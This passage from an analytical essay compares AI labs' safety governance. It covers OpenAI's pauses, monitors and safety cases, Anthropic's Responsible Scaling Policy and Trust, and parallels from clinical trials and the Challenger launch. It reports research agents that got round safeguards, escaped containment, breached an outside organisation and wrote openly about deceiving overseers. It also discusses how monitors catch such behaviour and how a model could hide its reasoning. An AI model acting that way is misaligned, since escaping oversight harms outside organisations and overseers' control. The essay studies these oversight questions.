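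It is also unclear whether the research model was Critical. OpenAI says in its technical report that the incident showed agents can find new flaws and successfully attack "hardened production environments". That is close to the framework's definition, but the attack took hundreds of agents working together, and they had one main target rather than many. The report mentions no assessment of the research model against the Critical threshold.

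The framework also had no threshold for the agents' misconduct, which was to get round their safeguards and act outside their task. It tracks three dangerous abilities instead. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "Undermining Safeguards" and "Long-range Autonomy" are Research Categories, meaning OpenAI was still working out how such behaviour could cause harm and how to test for it. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, is no firmer about research, since OpenAI writes there that risk assessment "may take place" during development.

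The duties in these documents apply to deployments and to models whose abilities staff already know. They therefore fail to cover a test of an unreleased model with unknown abilities, even when the test is more dangerous than most product launches.

OpenAI had ordinary security controls, set for the threat it expected at the time. They failed partly because of unknown flaws in another company's software, which are hard to blame on staff. The advice of 27 June was a staff decision and quite possibly an error. A different responder might have stopped the run, but a rule to stop after unauthorised contact between agents would have worked whoever was on call. OpenAI's plan of action also supports setting rules in advance, since it includes deciding who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

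California's lawsuit blames the organisation more broadly. ITPro reports that the attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is still an allegation, but if the state can prove anything like that number, a few bad decisions by individual responders would be a poor explanation.

### Pauses, monitors and draft safety cases

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning for models intended for release, and *Path to Astra* says this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. eWeek quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, as saying that OpenAI now had "requirements and expectations for safe development", which vary with risk.

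It was less clear who would enforce them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks, and moved senior employees to other teams. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the company denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each area of risk reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two accounts may describe the same reorganisation, in which the work continued but was no longer done by one central team.

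The most important change in OpenAI's August report is probably that staff are now expected to pause work after an alert unless they can show that the alert is false. In June the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new procedure, automated monitors read the reasoning and actions of frontier models during training and evaluation, and OpenAI aims to notify staff of anything worrying within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

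A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before staff continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and says a framework to codify the practices is still being prepared.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the draft in more detail. Staff and AI agents would check training tasks for flaws before use. A live monitor could pause a run automatically, and records of the agents' actions would go into storage that nobody can alter. Automatic graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing.

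The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so read literally, they would not have applied to the July test, which was an evaluation. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a later rule now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. That rule would have covered ExploitGym, but how much it would have helped depends on who approves the safety case and whether that person would have asked about impossible tasks and missing safeguards.

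The rule belongs to a system that OpenAI introduced in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central register of research jobs that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the register fails, the models stop too. The Insider reports that the company also keeps checking for models running outside the register. Such a register should make it much harder to overlook a running copy, which is what happened in late July. The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitor decides to stop a job, and in June staff made no such decision.

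### Reviews between research, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitors because it cannot yet count on the model to behave well. It says frontier training should take place without live internet access. As the model gains access to more systems, safety has to depend more on its tested behaviour.

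The company describes some of these checks as compulsory and others as possible.

| Decision | Check | Status in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a frontier reinforcement learning run | Structured safety documentation | Proposed in September |
| Run a research job in which a model acts as an agent | Approved safety case | Required, according to The Insider |
| Move a model from research to internal use, or from there to release | Safety review | Required |
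| Take the outcome to the Safety Advisory Group | Review by the group | "May" happen |
| Take the outcome to the board's Safety and Security Committee | Oversight by the committee | "May" happen |

The word "may" could mean that the advisory group reviews only hard cases, or that it reviews whatever research leaders choose to show it. The second would be a serious weakness, because researchers who want to start using a strong new model internally have an incentive to approve it. The older framework requires agents for staff use to go through its process if they substantially advance what AI can do. For other systems, the gate before internal deployment could consist of a review by colleagues.

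Kwon and Casper's concern about continuous retraining applies to these reviews as well, since each covers only the version that the reviewers saw.

Both gates also come after research, and the July breach happened during it. Even a strict review before internal deployment would not have covered a test of a model that was never going to advance to that stage. For such work, OpenAI depends on the safety case before the job starts and on the monitors while it runs.

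### OpenAI's evidence that the changes work

OpenAI has published two pieces of evidence for its new monitoring. All the figures are its own.

The first is a replay in which the company ran the July records through the expanded system to see when it would have raised the alarm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left ample time to stop the test.

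It is unclear when the 30 minutes began. OpenAI's timeline puts the first outside connection after the restart just after midnight on 8 July, and the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data about 76 hours later, early on 11 July. OpenAI probably counted from a later escape, on the night of 9 July, because "more than 30 hours" would be an odd way to describe 76. If so, the replay gives little evidence of whether the monitors would have caught the first connection.

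A replay is also an easy test. OpenAI built the new monitors knowing what had happened in July, and it says that hindsight made it better at recognising that kind of behaviour. The July agents were also unusually easy to catch in one respect, because OpenAI found that they wrote very openly about their attempts at deception. A later model that keeps such plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch, and Astra already controls its reasoning better than Sol does. A replay cannot show what staff would have done with the alert, and they had already received one on 27 June.

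The second piece of evidence is stronger because nobody staged it. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. In July, more than eleven days passed between the agents' first outside connection and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the breach.

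But containment had failed again two months after the company began rebuilding its defences, this time because of a mistake in its own settings. One quick detection is also not enough to estimate how often the monitors catch escapes, and any they miss would not appear in OpenAI's figures unless somebody found them another way. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

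OpenAI responded to what it found in September by pausing training and testing of its most capable models, its second pause in three months. The Insider says that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The decision to pause looks very different from the one in early July, when cyber tests restarted two days after staff discovered a serious compromise. But it is hard to credit the new procedure alone for the change. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, connects the pause with a series of incidents, and OpenAI was by then under public scrutiny, which also makes its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra hard to interpret.

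An independent inquiry could establish more about the staff's decisions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators would need, including complete transcripts, access to every model involved, searches of the training data and interviews with staff. Interviews would help most in understanding 27 June and 7 July, because logs can show that a run continued but not why people let it. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers who were among the people best placed to help. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they had been closely involved with the outside report.

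Pausing can also put a lab behind its rivals. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common standards, so that a cautious developer would not lose ground. The company said it had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable rules. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks that autumn, but InfoCom reports that Anthropic described the decision as unrelated to any safety incident.

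## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the dropped promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other labs did. It thereby accepted the disadvantage OpenAI complained about, that pausing helps rivals. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in February 2026, but it still delayed its next model nine months later.

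### Safety levels and the duty to stop

The early policy grouped risks into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required controls. Anthropic put its 2023 models at ASL-2. The commitments took an if-then form. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security for the model's weights and filters that block dangerous requests. If those protections weren't ready, the company had to pause until they were.

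This only works if the tests come early enough. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the first version called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or every three months. It also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. A Responsible Scaling Officer was in charge of carrying out the policy.

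The most important use of the early rules came in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had published plans for those protections seven months earlier, so they were ready in time for the release. The company calls this deadline effect a "forcing function" and counts it as a success of the policy. That seems fair, though Anthropic might have built some of them without a rule. Because the protections were ready, the release didn't test the promise to pause.

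### Revisions before 2026

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and not designed its tests in one area to provide the required buffer. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates.

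Anthropic's reason was that the short interval had pushed staff to test often rather than well. I find that plausible, and a three-day delay is minor. Still, the company had broken its own rules and then relaxed them, and it didn't need any outsider to agree that the looser rules were better.

A more serious change concerned ASL-4. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define each safety level before its models reached the one below, so that it wouldn't be writing the rules for a dangerous model while waiting to sell it. It dropped that promise in March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete objected that the main page listing policy versions didn't flag the change, although a marked-up document linked from that page discussed it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current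 policy did not include the detailed warning tests covered by the original promise.

Also in May 2025, about a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued that few employees could do so and that misuse by ordinary users was the larger danger.

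### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding standards into the second group.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for risk | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, whatever rivals do | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone |
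| Safeguards not ready | No training or deployment | Delay required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| More dangerous future models | Required safeguards for each threshold | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, as an industry recommendation |
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections, maintained or improved |
| Published evidence | Capability and Safeguards Reports, from 2024 | A Risk Report every three to six months |
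| Published plans | A public page, from 2024 | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that are not "hard commitments" |

Risk Reports are broader than the documents they replaced. They cover mostly the same topics as OpenAI's Safeguards Reports, but Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must admit when that risk is high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

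The reports also cover some internal models, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But the company has 30 days to publish its analysis after deciding that an internal model qualifies, and it assesses whether the decision to use the model was reasonable only afterward, in the next Risk Report. Such reports can reveal a bad decision, but they usually come too late to prevent it.

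The Roadmap sets targets for Anthropic's own safety work. One, which the company calls "eyes on everything", is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems. That would have been useful in a case like OpenAI's in July, where staff lost track of what their agents were doing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two other goals: launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Meeting these goals is easy to verify but doesn't show that a model has become safer.

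### Who decides, and how staff can object

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on any training or release that depends on it. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints most of the directors. As at OpenAI, management keeps the main right to decide.

The one important exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if a major reason for going ahead with a model is the argument that rivals' models already create similar dangers. OpenAI's rules let its leadership take rivals' models into account without any such vote. Anthropic's check depends on someone recognising that the argument was a major reason, and interpreting the policy is one of the officer's duties.

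Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person who raised the concern from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. In February 2026 it added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

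These are good channels, and Anthropic says its governance rules resemble those in the previous policy. But fewer things now count as a breach. Before February, an employee who saw the company training a model without adequate safeguards could report a violation. Under version 3.0, the same conduct may comply with the policy, so an employee who is worried about it may have no violation to report.

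### When Anthropic must still delay

Both remaining duties to delay concern a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

Anthropic must delay if it has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The duty lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs.

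Neither duty applies in a close race against a careless rival, or against one whose safeguards Anthropic can't assess. That may be the usual situation. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Dario Amodei's estimate that the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

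In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and said this had always been true. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### Can a company bind itself?

Anthropic dropped the broader promise to pause because it believed the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one lab pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace of development and the lab that paused loses influence. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

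The timing gave critics a reason to be suspicious. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that such judgements were more subjective than it would like. So the company loosened the rules when it would probably soon have had to do more to comply with them. Critics say that a promise a lab can rewrite at that point never constrained it.

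I think that goes a little too far, because a company that rewrites a promise has to publish the change, defend it, and face staff who joined because of the old text. Let *b* be what the company itself thinks it gains from a delay, *c* what it loses by delaying, and *a* what it loses by changing the rule. The company delays when *c* is less than *b* if it has no rule, and when *c* is less than *a* + *b* if it has one.

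Suppose a delay is worth $200 million to the lab in avoided risk, and amending the rule would cost it $300 million in lost trust and departing staff. The rule then changes the lab's decision only when the delay would cost between $200 million and $500 million. The lab would accept a cheaper delay even without the rule, and would amend the rule to avoid a more expensive one. Such a rule can get filters built on time, as in 2025, and still fail when obeying it might mean losing the lead. The lab may also lose less trust and fewer staff if it amends a rule early, before there is a particular model that everyone can see the rule would have stopped.

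GovAI cautiously sided with Anthropic. It thought being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but said the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the new policy and how other labs reacted. If a company is open about how weak its rule is, governments at least know not to rely on it.

Anthropic's argument about rivals depends on an assumption about what those rivals do when Anthropic stops. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first lab to build a very powerful model causes a catastrophe with probability 5 per cent if it is careful and 20 per cent if it is careless. If a careful lab and a careless lab are equally likely to be first, the total risk is 12.5 per cent. If the careful lab pauses, its own risk falls to 1 per cent, but its chance of being first falls to one in five, so the total risk rises to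 16.2 per cent.

| Case | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% | 12.5% |
| Pause, rival carries on as before | 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 20% | 16.2% |
| Pause, rival also slows and becomes safer | 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 14% | 11.4% |

On these numbers, a pause does harm if the rival carries on as before, but helps if the rival uses the extra time to cut its risk from 20 to 14 per cent. It is hard to know which is more realistic. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which suggests that a leader who slows down might take some pressure off the others. He thinks the lead is still worth having because it lets Anthropic start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers.

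Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sets off two races, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence. He believes that even the best lab's safety is badly inadequate, which would make this a poor trade-off. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can influence others from second place.

Another difficulty is that every lab can make Anthropic's argument, seeing itself as the careful one and waiting for strong evidence about the others before it commits to anything. Outside evaluators with access to several labs could supply some of that evidence, which is one reason to take seriously Anthropic's pledge to admit them. The argument is also much weaker for dangers that arise during a lab's own training and testing, because an agent that escapes from Anthropic's sandbox does damage whether or not OpenAI's agents are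 worse.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop

A rule is more binding if someone other than its author must agree to change it. At Anthropic the obvious candidate is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust holds Class T stock, whose only real use is to elect and remove directors. Its share of the board grew in stages and is now a majority.

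| Decision | What the Trust can do |
|---|---|
| Membership of the board | Elect and remove a majority of the directors |
| Dismissal of the chief executive | Nothing directly, though it can replace the directors who could |
| A change to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Advise the board, which decides |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' risks | Refuse approval |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Request it and approve the reviewers, since April 2026 |
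| Any other training run or release | Nothing directly |

The board had to consult the trustees about dropping the promise to pause but did not need their consent. If the trustees had objected strongly, they could have replaced directors. Replacing directors is a drastic way to settle a disagreement over one clause, and it is slow when the disagreement is about a launch next week.

Stockholders can also change the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original terms. Some changes needed the agreement of the trustees and either the stockholders or, until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, the directors. But a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. The article calls this a "failsafe" that protects investors if the trustees misuse their power. The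 required majority was to grow over time.

Those terms predate Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, creates five classes of stock. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, a single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* adds that a majority of the founders decides how to vote that share, so four people can control it.

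The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the people who run the company can remove the Trust's protection with their staff's support, although ordinary investors can't remove it on their own. Employees have a large financial stake in Anthropic's growth, but Amodei says many of them joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, so it isn't obvious how they would vote.

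The Trust will probably gain power as founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most founders have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company then, but he considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

The prospectus also warns investors that Anthropic's public mission may lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities. This warning makes it harder for a shareholder to claim later that a safety delay came as a surprise. It leaves management free to delay but does not require it to.

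### Delays that no rule required

Anthropic has used that freedom. It said in a post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Outside scrutiny may explain part of that response, as it may with OpenAI's pauses.

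Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that labs must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The October prospectus was less bold. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did.

On 30 November, Amodei announced steps that went further in a second essay, calling them "voluntary and unilateral". Mathur reports that Anthropic raised the standards it had to meet before pre-training its next frontier model and moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei again said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that make models more capable, and was now moving more than 100 others.

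IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one while tests continued. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances its capabilities can help develop a more powerful successor.

Anthropic's waiting period covers a stage that release gates miss, but it is only a sixth to a quarter as long as the initial wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

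Outsiders can't easily judge how much Anthropic is giving up. Six weeks matters when rivals are only a few months behind, and a company can't easily fake the transfer of more than 100 people. But smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Outsiders also can't tell whether the next model would have been ready for training that month.

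The delay came five weeks after Anthropic filed to go public, and Amodei presented it partly as a demonstration of principles he wants written into law. Those motives make it harder to predict whether Anthropic would do the same when it had less to gain from looking careful, though they don't make the delay less useful.

The waiting period could become especially harmful to Anthropic's business. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at that. Every day of waiting slows the work it has told investors it depends on.

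According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and he argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He promised to extend the training delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anyone will be able to see whether training has started by then, but they can't tell whether Anthropic met its new standards without knowing what those standards are. Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time. Writing the 14-day wait into the Responsible Scaling Policy would make it slightly harder to drop than it is now, because management would need the board's approval to remove it and would have to publish the change.

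## Gates in medicine, psychology and spaceflight

Medicine once had a problem much like the one with Anthropic's unpublished standards, because people reading a finished drug trial often couldn't tell what the researchers had originally set out to show. The field then required researchers to register their plans publicly. Psychology journals later went further and began accepting some studies before the results existed. NASA's launch reviews were more elaborate than the checks in either field, but the agency still lost two shuttles and their crews.

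### Heart trials before and after registration

A large drug trial measures many outcomes, such as heart attacks, strokes, deaths and blood pressure. Researchers name one of them, the primary outcome, as the main test of the treatment. If they can name it after seeing the data, they can choose whichever one makes the treatment look best.

By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking significantly beneficial on any one measure. With 20 independent measures, the chance that it looks beneficial on at least one is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40 per cent. The true figure would be lower because real measures overlap. For example, people who have fewer heart attacks also tend to live longer.

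Registration is meant to take away that choice. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers enter a trial's design and primary outcome. They can still switch outcomes later, but anyone who compares the entry with the published paper will notice.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

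| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Paper names a primary outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Treatment compared with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |

The drop from 57 to 8 per cent is much too large to be due to chance. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose the outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have claimed a success, close to the earlier 57 per cent.

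Other things could have caused the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin checked several of them. Comparing a new drug with an effective older one makes a benefit harder to show, but the later trials were no more likely to do this. Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should, if anything, have pushed the results towards success. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. None of the early trials was registered in advance and all of the later ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop.

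The dates in Kaplan and Irvin's data raise another doubt. Twelve of the 25 later trials began before 1997, so before the registry existed, and none of the 12 found a benefit. The researchers may still have registered before they saw any results, early enough to stop them choosing a convenient outcome. But Kaplan and Irvin establish only that the trials were registered before publication. Some of these teams may have committed to their outcomes in advance for another reason, such as closer supervision by the institute.

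A direct comparison of registered and unregistered trials is less encouraging. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* examined 169 acupuncture trials and found that 53 per cent of the registered ones had a significant primary result, against 56 per cent of the unregistered ones. Trials registered in advance had significant results slightly more often than the rest, at 58 per cent against 51, though the difference could easily be chance. If registration had the effect that the heart trials suggest, it should have shown up here, unless the researchers who registered also ran trials that were more likely to succeed.

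The share of null results can also rise without any new rule. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) covers 35 fertility trials in leading journals. Three of the five published in 2010–2015 found no significant effect, as did nine of the twelve published in 2021–2025. Meanwhile, the share of large trials rose from a fifth to more than four fifths. These samples are very small, but medical journal editors had required registration since 2005, so a new requirement can't explain the change.

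Many trials are also registered late or not at all, despite the editors' rule, as Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) note in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*. Of the 169 acupuncture trials, 105 had not been registered in advance. Registering a trial doesn't ensure that its results are published, either. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009) point out in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* that most registered cancer trials were still unpublished.

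The heart trials had a funder that helped to run them and cared about transparency. Many of the acupuncture trials probably had no similar oversight, which may be why registration made no visible difference there. A registry entry lets people detect a switched outcome, but someone still has to check the entry and then refuse to publish the paper or fund the next trial.

### Papers accepted before the results exist

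A psychologist who finds no effect may struggle to publish. This gives her a reason to try another analysis, drop a few participants whose data don't fit, or present a chance finding as the one she was looking for.

Some journals now offer a format called the Registered Report, which removes much of that reason. Researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data, and reviewers suggest changes. If the journal accepts the study, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the approved plan.

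Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

A rate of 96 per cent is hard to believe on its own terms. The share of studies with a positive result should be

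share positive = share of true hypotheses × power + share of false hypotheses × false-positive rate

where power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. If psychologists' hypotheses were true 60 per cent of the time, their studies had 70 per cent power, and the false-positive rate was 5 per cent, about 44 per cent of studies would succeed (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05). To reach 96 per cent honestly, nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study would have to detect it. But Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, notes that psychology studies are notorious for their low power.

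So the ordinary literature is probably missing a lot of failures. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from researchers changing what they do. An ordinary journal could receive the same studies as one that offers Registered Reports and reject those that found nothing. The editors would then have caused the gap, even though the researchers in both groups behaved the same way.

Researchers also choose which format to use. Someone who suspects that a famous finding is wrong has a good reason to pick the format that guarantees publication of a failed replication. *Registered Reports*, an article from the format's early years, recommends the format as a partial solution to the lack of rewards for replicating experiments and reporting negative results. If the format attracts doubtful hypotheses, it will have fewer positive results even if it doesn't change how anyone behaves. Scheel and colleagues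 cautiously call less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both, a "plausible factor".

A journal could tell these explanations apart by randomly assigning study plans to the two formats, then comparing how often researchers in each group changed their analysis and what got published. In surveys of research misconduct, scientists report such habits directly, but these surveys have other weaknesses.

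The format still has an advantage over a registry. A registry makes switching outcomes riskier but doesn't reduce the reward for it, so it depends on someone checking. A psychologist whose paper has already been accepted gains much less from a positive result, so she has less reason to switch outcomes.

### How NASA approved the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the disaster to a joint in the right booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings failed to keep hot gas from leaking through.

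NASA approved shuttle launches in four steps. Contractors certified their own parts in writing at Level IV. Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed them at Level III, the shuttle programme manager reviewed the whole vehicle at Level II, and the head of spaceflight held the final review at Level I. At Challenger's final review, on 15 January, no one raised a problem with the boosters.

Since 1982 NASA had listed the shuttle's booster seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after one of the seals failed in flight, the agency put a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Officials at Levels I and II, the two levels of shuttle management above his, did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

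On 27 January, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, worried that the cold would harden the rubber and make it seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using the hardened rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. That evening the engineers told Marshall about their concerns by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch against that advice.

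The managers at Marshall didn't like it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was "appalled" but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April to meet it.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without the engineers. Thiokol came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and recommended the launch. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

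Witnesses disagreed about how much Marshall influenced Thiokol's reversal. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified that NASA had "directed" Thiokol to reassess its data. Mulloy said the private discussion was Thiokol's own idea. The Commission concluded that Thiokol changed its position "at the urging of Marshall" and to please a major customer.

The engineers' evidence was incomplete. The worst leak had happened on the coldest flight, but gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and when Boisjoly was pressed for numbers he had none. When there is too little data to prove either case, the side that has to provide the proof loses. In an ordinary review this would have counted against the launch, because the contractor had to prove that its booster was ready. Lund testified that Thiokol had instead tried that night to prove the booster would fail,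 and couldn't. He said he realised only days later how unusual this was.

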